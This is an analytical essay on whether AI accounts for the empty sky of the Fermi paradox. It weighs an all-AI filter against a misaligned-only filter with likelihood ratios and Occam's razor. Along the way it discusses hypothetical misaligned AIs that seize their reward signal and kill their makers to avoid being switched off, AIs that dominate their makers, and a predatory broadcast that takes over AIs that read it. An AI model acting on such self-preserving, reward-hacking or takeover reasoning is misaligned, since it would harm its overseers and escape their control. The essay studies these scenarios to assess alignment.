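So an AI that seizes control of its reward signal has a strong reason to expand if it is patient, but almost none if it is impatient. An impatient one still has a reason to kill its makers, who might soon switch it off. Impatience is plausible because methods for training AI by reward commonly discount future reward. This mechanism would spare an aligned AI, which cares about what its makers want rather than about its own signal, so of the four candidates it comes closest to a filter on misaligned AI alone.

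Any such explanation still has to cover nearly every misaligned AI. The commenter who raised wireheading conceded that, with many civilizations, some would presumably build an AI that failed differently and went looking for energy. Another commenter thought that an AI that leaves the stars alone is probably a failed attempt at a friendly one, because more matter and energy help with almost any goal, and its designers would have had to deliberately penalize acquiring them. That is a little overstated, since accidental impatience could have the same effect. But designers who want an AI for long projects, such as developing medicines or managing a climate, have good reason to make it patient.

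Probes are a problem here too. The makers might launch some before they lose control, or the AI might launch them while it is still pursuing other goals, and the probes would keep going after it abandoned those goals. The AI also has to be dangerous enough to end the civilization. If it only stimulates itself, its makers will switch it off and build a better one.

### Rivals that destroy one another

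Several misaligned AIs on the same planet might fight a war that none of them survives. An aligned AI would avoid such a war if it were the only AI there, or if its makers had learned to cooperate before they built it.

A war that kills everybody is possible, but a race with one winner is more likely. According to *Space races settling the universe fast*, a report from Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute, when two groups of the same species compete and each can see what the other has, the group with more resources shuts the other out completely. Such a race would leave one expanding civilization for us to see, so it wouldn't explain an empty sky.

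War also does little to separate aligned AI from misaligned AI. Two hostile nations might each build an AI that does exactly what its own leaders want, and those AIs could fight as bitterly as two misaligned ones. The risk of war depends on how many independent powers there are and whether they can make agreements. Superintelligences with odd goals could agree to divide the Galaxy as easily as any others, and most of them would prefer half of it to a ruined planet.

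AIs from different planets might stay hidden instead of fighting. A commenter on the 2012 post proposed that several could be spreading through the Galaxy very quietly, each afraid that an older one will notice and destroy it. The discussion produced a game in which, roughly, a hundred players each choose to expand or hide. The oldest player can beat all the others, but nobody knows who it is. If the oldest expands, it wins a large prize L and everyone else gets nothing. If it hides, every player that hid gets a small prize S and the rest get nothing.

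Suppose that everyone else hides. Hiding then brings S for certain, while expanding brings L one time in a hundred, so on average expanding is better whenever

L > 100 × S

A paperclip-maker that values every star equally would value the Galaxy about a hundred billion times as much as its home system, so it would expand without hesitation. A species like ours might not, because, as the commenter said, most of us would reject a plan with a 50% chance of colonizing Mars and a 50% chance of wiping out humanity. An AI aligned with a cautious species would therefore hide, while the misaligned maximizer would take the risk, which is the opposite of what a misaligned-only filter requires. Other readers doubted that anyone could expand and hide at the same time, because an industry that collects the energy of whole stars gives off heat that is visible from far away and hard to conceal.

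### An older civilization that stops newcomers

The remaining candidate is sometimes called the dominant old species. In this scenario, one civilization, or its AI, got a long head start and now keeps dangerous newcomers from spreading. This has an advantage over the other candidates because a single enforcer can silence everybody, so thousands of separate AIs don't each have to fail for their own reasons.

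An early civilization could probably get its enforcers into position. If it is feasible to send probes to every reachable galaxy, as Armstrong and Sandberg argue, watching one galaxy should be much easier. A commenter on the 2012 post describes a version called "The Berzerker's Garden", in which the oldest civilization in the Galaxy likes to expand but also to preserve things. It has buried outposts deep in the crust of every planet, including Earth, and a species suddenly disappears when it becomes able and inclined to turn the Galaxy into fast-food restaurants. In this scenario, nobody can fool the watchers, because they have observed our whole history and made their plans for us before we discovered fire.

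An enforcer would explain an untouched Earth as well as an empty sky, which an ordinary predator would not. It also needn't collect the energy of whole stars, so it might stay hidden more easily than an expanding industry. But this explanation assumes that one superintelligence spread everywhere and that it prefers to leave almost all the stars unused. We have no evidence of an enforcer beyond the silence it is supposed to explain.

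An enforcer would probably judge a new AI by how it treats others, because the enforcer's own safety depends on that and not on whether the AI is aligned with its makers. It would then destroy an AI that faithfully serves a species of conquerors, and ignore one that has killed its makers but stays in its home system, stimulating its own reward signal.

An enforcer might still care about alignment for two reasons. An AI that killed its makers has shown that it is willing to kill those in its way, so the enforcer might expect it to treat its neighbours the same way. And if makers still control their AI, they can make promises on its behalf. Neither reason seems strong. The neighbours could learn more about a superintelligence by watching what it builds and where it sends its probes than by knowing whether it killed its makers. An enforcer that cared about the makers for their own sake would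 presumably step in before their AI killed them.

Even if an enforcer did select for alignment, we should see the AIs it approved of, unless it stopped them from expanding too, which would make it a filter on all AI. Another comment on the same post describes a version in which an older species' AI lets others get about as far as we have but never lets them colonize galaxies, which would stop aligned and misaligned AIs alike. The commenter thought this was possible, but hoped that there is a hidden reason why life like ours is rare.

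The comments on Raiden's post include a stranger variant of this scenario, in which a predatory AI broadcasts a message so complex that only another AI could find and read it, and reading it destroys or takes over the reader. This trap would catch any curious, careless AI, and aligned AIs might be especially likely to listen if their makers had always wanted to hear from aliens.

### The missing aligned survivors

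Even if one of these mechanisms stopped every misaligned superintelligence, any aligned ones could still expand, and many of their makers would want them to. We don't see aligned ones either. A filter on all AI would explain both absences, but if the filter stopped only misaligned AI, we would need another explanation for the absence of aligned AI.

One possibility is that almost nobody succeeds at alignment. Raiden accepted this, writing that the hypothesis would imply that "friendliness is super hard" and that most of the destroyed civilizations probably thought they had solved the problem when they switched their AI on. That would be bad news for us. But ordinary difficulty would not explain failure nearly everywhere. If there had been 10¹⁶ civilizations, as in the earlier illustration, and one in a million had solved alignment, there would have been ten billion successes. In the comments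 Raiden suggested a shared cause, a complicated and persuasive proof that an AI is safe, with a well-hidden flaw, which convinces most researchers on most planets. This explanation would work best if the flaw lay in the mathematics itself, where any species might miss it, and less well if it came from habits of thought that aliens may not share.

Some civilizations would also be too frightened of AI to build it. One reader of Raiden's post therefore doubted that danger from AI could be the filter, and asked what would destroy a planet whose absolute ruler lives for a thousand years and can block research into any technology. Such a civilization could try to reach the stars slowly, without a superintelligence. A filter on misaligned AI alone would not stop it, so we would still need to explain why we see no such civilizations. *The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination* argues that nobody could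 get far into space without enough computation to build AI. That would help explain their absence, but the cause would be the ruler's ban rather than misalignment.

Alternatively, there may have been so few civilizations that they could easily all have failed at alignment. But then an early filter explains the silence. A rogue AI built on Earth might still destroy itself or stay at home, but the silence wouldn't be evidence that it would.

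The last possibility is that aligned superintelligences hold back on purpose. This has some appeal, because evolved creatures often value restraint and respect for others' territory, and an AI with randomly chosen goals probably wouldn't. But *The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination* gives a good reason to doubt it. If an AI does not dominate its makers, they keep their ambitions, so the sky stays empty only if the makers and the AI each choose a small footprint or fail to achieve a large one.

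The values an aligned AI takes from its makers would also give it reasons to expand into space. Besides backups, Ivliev suggests in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* that an AI might send probes to preserve life and knowledge or to study rare biospheres. Most makers would probably want at least one of these. Ivliev's probes could be hard to see, which makes quiet expansion more plausible than no expansion. But if quiet expansion can hide aligned AIs, it could also hide misaligned ones, and the silent sky would not require a filter that stops them.

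## How strongly the silence favours either filter

Neither kind of AI filter has a well-established cause, but the silence could still favour one over the other. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly it does so. It is the probability of an empty sky under one hypothesis divided by the probability under the other. A ratio of 1 would mean the silence doesn't help us choose between the two filters, while a ratio of 1,000 would nearly settle the matter for anyone who started out undecided. Nobody knows these probabilities, so the calculations here are illustrations.

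### The chance of seeing nothing

Let K be the expected number of civilizations within view that build a superintelligence. "Within view" means close enough that we would know about a visible expansion by now, either from telescopes or because it had reached the solar system. Let a be the fraction of these superintelligences that are aligned (in an earlier formula, a was the chance of falling to a rogue AI). Finally, let gA be the chance that an aligned one expands visibly, and gM the chance that a misaligned one does. The number of expansions we should expect to see is then

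S = K × [a × gA + (1 − a) × gM]

and the probability of seeing none at all is

e^(−S)

where e is about 2.718. To see where this comes from, suppose that S is 1 and that many planets share it equally. With ten planets, each has a one in ten chance of producing an expansion, and the chance that all ten fail is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. With a thousand planets it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 36.8%, and adding more planets hardly changes it. Sandberg and colleagues use the same approximation for the chance that a galaxy is empty. Grimaldi and Marcy (2018), in *Bayesian approach to SETI*, use it for the chance that a radio survey finds no signals.

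The silence is evidence only about S. S is 1 if there is one civilization and its AI is sure to expand. It is also 1 if there are a hundred civilizations, one in a hundred builds an aligned AI, and only aligned AIs expand. It is 1 again if there are 10¹⁶ civilizations and each AI, aligned or not, has one chance in 10¹⁶ of expanding. We would see an empty sky 37% of the time in all three cases, so the silence doesn't favour any of them over the others.

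An early filter or a late filter that acts before AI makes K small. K is also small if AI is too hard to build, although that counts as an all-AI filter. The other all-AI filters make both gA and gM small, while a misaligned-only filter makes only gM small.

### From one civilization to ten billion

Suppose one superintelligence in a hundred is aligned. If no filter acts on AI, gA and gM are both 1. A perfect misaligned-only filter leaves gA at 1 and lowers gM to 0, and a perfect all-AI filter lowers both to 0. The table shows the probability of the silence in each case.

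| Filter on AI | K = 1 | K = 100 | K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 1 in 10⁴³ | 1 in 10⁴³⁴ |
| Misaligned-only | 99% | 37% | 0.0045% |
| All-AI | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With only one civilization, the two filters explain the silence about equally well. With a thousand, the misaligned-only filter in this example removes 99% of them and leaves ten aligned AIs that we ought to see, so the silence favours the all-AI filter by about 22,000 to 1. Sandberg and colleagues make the general point that 99% of civilizations destroying themselves "would do little to resolve the paradox".

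So the answer depends on K, and our ignorance about the origin of life alone makes K uncertain by a huge factor. One way to represent this is to treat every order of magnitude from 10⁻²⁰ to 10¹⁰ as equally likely and average over them. The probability of silence is then

- 65.8% with no filter on AI
- 72.5% with a misaligned-only filter
- 100% with an all-AI filter

The silent sky favours the all-AI filter over the misaligned-AI filter by a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.725, or about 1.4 to 1. If we thought the two equally probable before looking at the sky, we should now raise the probability of the all-AI filter from 50% to 58%, which is a very small change.

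The ratio is small because the range of K covers 30 orders of magnitude. With no filter on AI, silence is nearly certain when K is well below 1 and nearly impossible when it is well above 1, so about 20 of the 30 orders of magnitude are compatible with an empty sky. A misaligned-only filter that removes 99% of AIs moves the boundary from 1 to 100, which adds only two more. (The exact figures are slightly lower than 20/30 and 22/30 because the change at the boundary is gradual.)

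The misaligned-only filter also explains little of the silence in this calculation. About 92% of the probability of silence under this filter comes from values of K below 1, where we would usually see an empty sky even without any filter on AI. Even if something destroys every misaligned superintelligence, the most likely reason for the silence is that almost no civilisation gets far enough to build one.

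### How much depends on the range

The ratio of 1.4 to 1 depends as much on the chosen range of K as on the silence of the sky. The next table changes only that range.

| Range of K | Silence with no filter on AI | Silence with a misaligned-only filter | Ratio in favour of an all-AI filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰ | 91% | 92% | 1.1 to 1 |
| 10⁻²⁰ to 10¹⁰ | 66% | 72% | 1.4 to 1 |
| 10⁻²⁰ to 10¹⁶ | 55% | 60% | 1.7 to 1 |
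| 1 to 10¹⁰ | 1% | 18% | 5.7 to 1 |
| 1,000 to 10¹⁰ | effectively 0 | 0.00003% | 3.9 million to 1 |

Raising the top of the range to 10¹⁶, the number of civilizations in the earlier illustration, makes little difference, but raising the bottom matters much more. Someone who is sure that at least a thousand civilizations within view have built superintelligence should find the silence overwhelming evidence against a misaligned-only filter, unless alignment is much rarer than one in a hundred. The silence should barely change the view of someone who allows for a nearly lifeless universe.

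The bottom of the range is also the hardest part to justify. Lacki (2016), in *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences*, shows that treating all orders of magnitude equally can give strange results, even though it seems reasonable when we don't know the order of magnitude of the chance that intelligence evolves on a planet. Physics suggests that the observable universe can have no more than about e^(3 × 10¹²²) configurations, so we could take the lowest possible chance to be around one in 10 to the power of 10¹²². The prior probability that anyone else exists in the observable universe would then be about 10⁻¹²². Someone who started with this prior would have to conclude that they were hallucinating if an alien spacecraft landed in front of them, and no other evidence could convince them that aliens exist either.

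Lacki's alternative starts from the number of conditions that intelligence requires. If there are ten, and each holds half the time, intelligence appears on one planet in 1,024. If there are a hundred, it appears on about one in 10³⁰. Since we don't know whether the number is closer to ten or to ten thousand, Lacki treats each order of magnitude as equally likely (more precisely, the prior is uniform in ln(1 − ln P), where P is the chance that intelligence evolves at a suitable site). This allows extremely small values of P without letting them dominate the estimate. With a lower limit on P based on the number of possible genomes, Lacki gets an 18% probability that aliens exist in the observable universe. Other assumptions give between 1.4% and 47%.

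Estimates like these limit the likelihood ratio without any need to choose a range for K. If we are alone, the sky is silent whatever AI would have done. So if the chance that we are alone is u, a misaligned-only filter must make the silence at least as probable as u, and the ratio in favour of an all-AI filter can't be more than

1 / u

Lacki's main estimate gives an 82% chance that we are alone, which limits the ratio to 1.2 to 1. His most crowded alternative raises the limit to 1.9 to 1. Sandberg and colleagues estimate a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe, before considering the silence, which raises it to 2.6 to 1. Kipping's evidence that life starts quickly could cut that 38% to around 5% and raise the limit to 20 to 1. Evidence about when microbes first appeared on Earth may therefore affect the choice between the two AI filters more than anything we know about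 AI.

### Leaks

The calculation so far has unfairly favoured the all-AI filter by assuming that it never fails. The table instead assumes that a small share of superintelligences, aligned or not, get through it. It compares this leaky all-AI filter with a perfect misaligned-only filter, again using the range from 10⁻²⁰ to 10¹⁰ and assuming that one AI in a hundred is aligned.

| Share of AIs that get through the all-AI filter | Probability of silence | Ratio in favour of the all-AI filter |
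|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.38 to 1 |
| 1 in 100 million | 92.5% | 1.28 to 1 |
| 1 in a million | 85.8% | 1.18 to 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 79.2% | 1.09 to 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 72.5% | 1 to 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 69.2% | 0.95 to 1 |

If one civilization in a hundred succeeds at alignment, a misaligned-only filter leaves one visible AI in a hundred. An all-AI filter that lets one AI in a hundred through explains the silence equally well, and one that lets more through explains it less well. In general, the all-AI filter explains the silence better only if it lets AIs through less often than civilizations succeed at alignment. If alignment succeeds only once in a million times, an all-AI filter that lets one AI in 10,000 through would be the poorer explanation.

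Leaks lower the probability of silence much less under a misaligned-only filter, which already lets aligned AIs through. If one misaligned AI in a hundred also got past it, the number of visible AIs would roughly double, but the probability of silence would fall only from 72.5% to 71.5%.

The blogger Scott Alexander made a similar point about climate change in 2014, in a passage quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Great Filter*. He argued that global warming can't kill 999,999,999 in every billion civilizations, because "occasionally one manages to make it to space before frying their home planet". Even a disaster that did kill that many would leave an average of one survivor per billion. With ten billion civilizations, the chance of an empty sky would be e^(−10), or about one in 22,000.

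A leak in the filter can lower the probability of silence much more than an equal doubt about whether the filter exists. Suppose we are 90% sure that a physical barrier makes interstellar travel impossible and hides whatever AIs do at home. The barrier either stops everyone or doesn't exist, so the probability of silence is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.658, or about 97%. If the barrier certainly exists but each AI has a 10% chance of getting past it, the probability falls to 69%, barely above the 65.8% expected with no filter. A shared cause therefore keeps its advantage over separate hazards even if we are unsure that it is real.

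### What if we have missed them?

The calculation also assumes that we would notice every visible expansion. Grimaldi and Marcy include the chance of detection. In their model, the number of signals a survey should find is the average number crossing the Earth multiplied by the chance of detecting each one. A survey that finds nothing can therefore rule out only averages much larger than one divided by that chance. A radio search of 692 nearby stars suggested that fewer than about one in a thousand has a transmitter as powerful as our planetary radars, with a signal that crosses the Earth. Over the whole Galaxy, that is compatible with anything from no signals to millions. Even if we searched out to about a thousand light-years and found nothing, there would be an over 10% chance that more than about a hundred such signals were reaching us from farther away.

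An AI that takes over star systems should be easier to notice than a transmitter, but we haven't searched thoroughly for that either. Suppose we would have noticed only one expansion in a hundred, whatever the AI's goals. The probability of silence then rises to 72.5% with no filter on AI and 79.2% with a misaligned-only filter, and the advantage of the all-AI filter shrinks from a factor of 1.4 to 1.3.

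This assumes that we miss each expansion independently, but we could also miss all of them for the same reason. Sandberg and colleagues point out that the two kinds of failure have very different effects. If we fail independently each time, a large enough number of civilizations will make up for it, because sooner or later we will notice one. But if there is a chance f that something systematically keeps us from recognising any of them, the probability of silence becomes

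f + (1 − f) × e^(−S)

which never falls below f, however many civilizations there are. With a thousand civilizations, the silence favoured the all-AI filter by 22,000 to 1. If we allow a 10% chance that all expanding AIs look natural to us, the ratio drops to 10 to 1. The quiet expansion described in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* would be a systematic failure of this kind, since it expects AIs to give up "flags, crewed heroism, and imperial scale" but still send out probes. Quiet expansion would have to leave the Earth alone as well, because an AI that had used our planet for raw materials would not have escaped our attention.

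### What we can infer about alignment

People have drawn opposite conclusions about alignment from the same empty sky. The formula for S shows why.

Under a perfect misaligned-only filter, gA is 1 and gM is 0, so S = K × a. Silence is then more probable if a is small, so observing it should make us more confident that alignment is rare. Raiden concludes from this that alignment must be extremely hard if AI is the filter. However, the evidence is weak because the range of K is wide. Suppose we start by giving equal probability to a world where half of all superintelligences are aligned and one where only one in a hundred is. The probability of silence is 66.8% in the first and 72.5% in the second, so our confidence that alignment is rare should rise from 50% to 52%. Even if only one in a million were aligned, the probability of silence would be no more than 86%.

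Raiden's conclusion becomes much stronger if we know that many civilizations have built superintelligence. If a thousand have, an aligned fraction of one in a thousand gives a 37% chance of silence, while a fraction of one in a hundred gives less than one chance in 20,000. We can't infer from the silence that there have been so many, so we would need some other reason to believe it.

If both kinds of AI are equally likely to expand, with the same chance g, then

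S = K × [a × g + (1 − a) × g] = K × g

and a drops out completely. The silence is then no evidence at all about how many AIs are aligned. This would be true whether g was 1 or one in a trillion, so neither an all-AI filter nor the absence of any filter on AI gives us a reason to be more hopeful or less hopeful about alignment.

The silence can also favour alignment, if civilizations generally prefer to stay at home and their aligned AIs respect this, but misaligned AIs expand. Then gA is 0, gM is 1, and S = K × (1 − a). The preference for staying at home can explain the silence of many civilizations only if misaligned AI is extremely rare. If 99% of superintelligences are misaligned, the probability of silence is 65.8%, the same as if no civilization had this preference.

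*The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination* takes the silence as evidence against aligned futures in which AI helps its makers pursue their own ambitions without ruling over them. If such futures reliably led to long-term flourishing, the post argues, "the sky would look different". If half of all superintelligences leave their makers free to expand and the makers do so, while the other half keep everyone at home, the probability of silence is 66.8%, against 100% if all of them keep everyone at home. That ratio of 1.5 to 1 is far too small to support the post's advice that researchers should aim for a more humane form of domination. The post gets a stronger result because it gives little weight to the possibility that humanity is first, and so starts with a large K.

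### Is a misaligned AI easier to notice?

The post that opened a LessWrong debate argued that the silence counts more heavily against unfriendly AI than against friendly AI (roughly, misaligned and aligned AI). An AI that pursues only its own growth can spread more easily than one that has to look after its makers and their planet, so it should outcompete the other. If one had arisen anywhere in the Galaxy in the past ten billion years or so, it would have turned our solar system into computer hardware by now. Friendly AIs might still be out there, because they might choose to leave inhabited systems alone. The post concluded that either we are alone in the Galaxy or other intelligent species exist and have never produced a paperclip-maximizer.

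Most of the replies disagreed. One reader said that even if kindness slowed an AI from 99.9999% of the speed of light to 99.999%, the sky would look the same to us. Over 100,000 light-years, the kinder AI would arrive about eleven months later. Somebody asked what would happen if kindness slowed it to 1% of the speed of light. The journey would then take ten million years. If such AIs had been setting out at a steady rate for five billion years, at most 0.2% of them would still be on their way. gA would fall from 1 to 0.998, a negligible change compared with the other uncertainties.

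It is also unclear why a conscience would slow an AI down much. Other participants pointed out that most places have no life that an AI would need to protect, and that an AI travelling between galaxies would have nothing to avoid. A friendly AI would have reasons to hurry. It might want to reach distant resources before an unfriendly one did, or use them to support as many happy lives as possible.

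The original post's better argument was that some AIs might leave inhabited systems alone. Such an AI could fill much of the Galaxy without our noticing, because we could detect it only with telescopes, whereas an AI that spares nothing would have destroyed the Earth. To weight this argument generously, suppose that we would certainly know about any misaligned AI within view, but would notice only half of the aligned ones. With K spread over the wide range, the probability of silence is 66.7% in a world where 90% of superintelligences are aligned and 65.9% in a world where only 10% are. The silence therefore favours the world with more alignment by about 1.01 to 1.

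Even that small advantage depends on aligned AIs being kind to strangers, and AIs could be loyal to their makers without being kind to anyone else. And if a benevolent AI were nearby, we would have to explain why it had watched so much suffering on Earth without helping. One participant compared this to theodicy, the problem of why a good God permits evil.

Others have objected to drawing conclusions about AI from the silence. In another discussion, someone asked why it should matter whether aliens build friendly or unfriendly AI, any more than whether they have scales or feathers, unless one kind is much more likely to send out colonists. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly tweeted that the Fermi paradox is "orthogonal to AI issues", because both evolved creatures and superintelligences could build fast probes (Yudkowsky 2023).

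The argument still recurs, for example in *nesiacel's shortform*, which reasons that a misaligned AI seeking energy would surround stars with solar collectors. Since we have seen none, it concludes that such AIs must be rare or hiding from one another, or that we are alone. One reply notes that the same reasoning applies to any aliens who want to expand. Another objects that we have examined only about 1% of stars and might not recognise the collectors if we saw them.

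The most sensible position in the LessWrong debate was that the silence should make us a little more confident that AI can be aligned, even though alignment explains almost none of the silence. One participant suggested that an aligned AI would be slightly more likely to leave the stars alone, because evolved goals are more likely than random ones to include restraint. Others agreed, but added that aligned and misaligned AIs would both still expand nearly every time.

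Both halves of the compromise hold in the model. Suppose every misaligned AI expands visibly but one aligned AI in ten does not, so that gA is 0.9. As before, the comparison is between a world where 90% of AIs are aligned and one where 10% are.

| K | Silence if 90% are aligned | Silence if 10% are aligned | Ratio in favour of more alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 37% | 1.08 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10³⁹⁵ | 1 in 10⁴³⁰ | 10³⁵ to 1 |
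| 10⁻²⁰ to 10¹⁰ | 66.0% | 65.8% | 1.002 to 1 |

The huge ratio in the second row is misleading. If we knew that there had been a thousand civilizations, the silence would favour widespread alignment enormously, but silence would still be practically impossible in either world. We should conclude that there were never a thousand civilizations, or that something stops both kinds of AI, long before we accept odds of one in 10³⁹⁵. Once we allow for those possibilities, the silence is almost no evidence for alignment.

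Two weeks after starting the debate, the post's author added a note accepting that any difference in how the two kinds of AI spread is tiny compared with the evidence that neither exists nearby. Even the direction of the difference is uncertain. If machines not shaped by natural selection stay put, as Rees and Livio suggested in Scientific American, an AI with its makers' evolved goals would be more likely to spread than one with accidental goals, and the silence would count very slightly against alignment instead.

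## Which hypothesis is simpler

The silence favours the all-AI filter by only about 1.4 to 1, so the misaligned-AI filter could still be more probable if it was slightly more plausible to begin with. People often try to settle such questions with Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit the facts equally well. But the razor has several versions, and they do not all favour the same filter. If the simpler explanation is the one that takes fewer words to state, the all-AI filter looks simpler, because "nothing gets through" is shorter than "nothing misaligned gets through, and hardly anything is aligned".

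### What counts as simple

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* distinguishes parsimony (postulating few kinds of thing) from elegance (having few and concise principles). The two can conflict. Astronomers who postulated Neptune before anyone had seen it added a planet but avoided complicating the laws of motion. The philosopher John Burgess argues that scientists are really trying to avoid multiplying causal mechanisms.

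In *Fermi's Paradox*, Ćirković (2009) applies this idea to the silence and prefers explanations with few independent causes. A single gamma-ray burst, for example, could cause mass extinctions across a large part of the Galaxy. If every civilization instead destroys itself with nuclear weapons, there are as many causes as civilizations, and they all have to produce the same result.

One can also count assumptions. Berezin (2018), in *"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox*, cites a rule of thumb that divides the number of phenomena a theory explains by the number of assumptions it makes. Most explanations of the silence do badly by this rule, because they make several controversial assumptions to explain one phenomenon. However, there is no standard way to count assumptions. "Interstellar travel is impossible" is one assumption, but "every AI prefers to stay at home" could count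 as one assumption or as one per AI.

A more exact version measures the length of a description. Harold Jeffreys, a pioneer of Bayesian statistics, proposed giving a law of nature a prior probability of

2^(−k)

where k measures the complexity of its equation, so that each extra unit of complexity halves the probability. This works only if we agree on a language, since a hypothesis that is long in one language may be short in another. "Aligned" is a single word in writing about AI, but someone who had to define it in terms of atoms and forces would need a great many pages.

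The last version needs no separate rule in favour of simplicity. MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, starts from Bayes' theorem:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

MacKay points out that the likelihood ratio already penalises complex theories, whether or not we also favour simple ones in the prior odds. A theory that could have fitted many different observations must spread its probability over all of them, which leaves less for the one we made. For example, the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11 fits both the rule "add 4" and a cubic formula with awkward fractions. If the first number and the step could each be any whole number from −50 to 50, about one arithmetic sequence in 10,000 would begin this way. With similar ranges for its fractions, the cubic formula would produce these numbers about once in 400 billion tries. The data therefore favour "add 4" by about forty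 million to one, even if we had no initial preference.

Description length and the Bayesian penalty are closely related. In the blog discussion *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011), MacKay calls them complementary languages. We should still avoid penalizing the same complexity twice, once in the prior and again in the likelihood.

### One cause and no exceptions

The all-AI filter is simplest when its cause is physical. If no machine can survive the journey between stars, that one fact explains why we see neither aligned nor misaligned AIs, and we don't need a separate explanation for the aligned ones.

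The misaligned-only filter needs one explanation for what stops misaligned AIs and another for why there are almost no aligned ones, and both must hold together. MacKay describes a similar coincidence in the old Earth-centred model of the planets. For every planet, two of the model's extra numbers happened to match the period and radius of the Sun's supposed circle around the Earth. Copernicus's model put the Sun at the centre and didn't need this coincidence.

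However, "something stops every AI" may only restate the silence. Dougan comes close to this by rewriting the Fermi paradox as "Machines will not become conscious, otherwise we would see them colonizing the universe". The evidence for the cause is then the same silence it is meant to explain. Such a hypothesis is very short and fits the silent sky perfectly, but only because it leaves out how every AI is stopped, which would take the most space to describe.

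That missing part could also be many different causes. Some AIs might die in wars, others in accidents, and the rest might be content to stay home. We could call these causes an all-AI filter because the result would be the same everywhere, but they would still be separate causes.

Michael Hart made a similar objection in 1975, in a passage that Wright, Mullan and colleagues quote in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014). Hart argued that even if the inhabitants of Vega III had no interest in visiting us in 600,000 BC, they might have felt differently a thousand years later. Even if they never changed their minds, that would tell us nothing about the inhabitants of Procyon IV. Wright and colleagues use the term "monocultural fallacy" for applying an explanation that might hold for one culture to all cultures at all times. Such an explanation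 could still work if there have been only a few spacefaring species, but they point out that this amounts to saying that intelligent life is rare.

An all-AI filter that depends on what AIs want is open to this objection, but a physical barrier is not.

Nor does having no exceptions make a hypothesis more probable. Karl Popper objected to Jeffreys that every straight line is also a parabola whose squared term is zero, so a law can't be more likely to be a straight line than to belong to the family of parabolas that includes straight lines. Similarly, anything that stops every AI also stops every misaligned AI, so "all misaligned AIs fail" must be at least as probable as "all AIs fail". Someone who gives the first claim 10% and the second 4% leaves 6% for the misaligned-only filter, which adds that aligned AIs can get through. If they gave the second claim 9% instead, only 1% would be left.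 Both assignments are consistent, so we can't determine from logic alone which filter is more probable.

### When the exception comes with the cause

The hypothesis of a misaligned-only filter can be simpler than it sounds if it includes a specific mechanism. The best example is an impatient AI that seizes its own reward signal. This version needs no separate exemption for aligned AIs, and the reason to expect such an AI comes from how people train AI, not from the silent sky.

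This mechanism covers only impatient AIs that care about their reward. Something else would have to stop a patient AI, or one that wants paperclips. Raiden's unstable AIs raise the same problem, because "unstable" covers at least three different faults. The more kinds of misaligned AI the hypothesis tries to rule out, the more separate causes it needs.

The hypothesis that an old civilization destroys newcomers would avoid the list. It is about as simple as the gamma-ray burst hypothesis by Ćirković's way of counting, because one cause acts on many planets. But it is much more complex if we measure simplicity by length of description, since we have to specify a civilization that spread everywhere, hid itself, left the stars alone and objects to some newcomers but not others.

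The second story, that aligned AIs are rare, may not be an extra assumption either, since many people who have never thought about the silent sky believe that alignment is hard. But it matters how rare aligned AIs would have to be. The earlier calculation of the likelihood ratio fixed their share at one in a hundred. The table compares that calculation with one that treats the share as unknown, with every order of magnitude from one in ten billion up to one equally likely. Both still assume that the filter stops every misaligned AI and that every aligned one expands visibly.

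| Expected number of civilizations that build superintelligence | Silence if one AI in a hundred is aligned | Silence if the share is unknown | Ratio in favour of an all-AI filter if the share is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0045% | 67% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 1 million | effectively 0 | 37% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 1 billion | effectively 0 | 8% | 13 to 1 |

The 67% in the first row is roughly what MacKay calls an Occam factor, the share of a parameter's original range that is still plausible given the data. With a thousand civilizations, an empty sky is likely only if fewer than about one AI in a thousand is aligned. That leaves about seven of the ten orders of magnitude in the original range, so the penalty for having an adjustable parameter is small.

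Treating the aligned share as unknown changes some of the earlier results a great deal. For someone sure that between a thousand and ten billion civilizations had built superintelligence, the ratio in favour of the all-AI filter was 3.9 million to 1 and is now about 3 to 1. For someone who also allows for a nearly lifeless universe, it was 1.4 to 1 and is now 1.2 to 1.

The range is generous to the misaligned-only filter, though. Half of it lies below one in 100,000, and failure on that scale would probably need a second shared cause, which we would have to count as an extra assumption.

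### Two arguments from the debate

In *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox*, Walton calls it "a contrived scenario" that an AI would wipe out its makers and then not expand. Whether it is contrived depends on why the AI kills. The probability of the scenario is the probability that an AI kills its makers, multiplied by the probability that it stays at home if it does. If it killed them for their resources, the second probability is low, since it would have the same reason to go to other stars. If it only wanted to protect its reward for the next few decades, the second probability is high. If a physical barrier keeps it at home, the second probability is 1 whatever the AI wants. Walton's objection is therefore a good one against any filter that relies on a resource-seeking AI, the kind most people worry about, choosing to stay at home, but not against a filter that relies on a physical barrier.

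Walton proposes instead that a single event kills both the makers and their machines. This is simpler for any one planet, because it replaces two events with one. But the event still has to happen separately on every planet, so it is only a small improvement by Ćirković's standard.

A commenter on *The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination* also argues that domination is the simpler hypothesis. Without it, in the commenter's view, an empty sky needs "a double explanation", one for why we don't see the makers and one for why we don't see their AI, while a single AI in control explains it "with fewer assumptions".

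Invented numbers show how much this helps. Suppose that the makers and the AI each have a 50% chance of staying small. Where neither rules the other, both stay small one time in four. Where the AI rules, the civilization stays small one time in two. For ten civilizations, the chance that all are silent is

0.25¹⁰ ≈ 1 in a million without domination

0.5¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 1,000 with it

Domination explains the silence about a thousand times better, but still poorly. A shared physical cause would explain it ten times better still, even if we thought it had only a 1% chance of existing. The argument removes an assumption about each planet, but adds the assumption that AI takes control on practically all of them.

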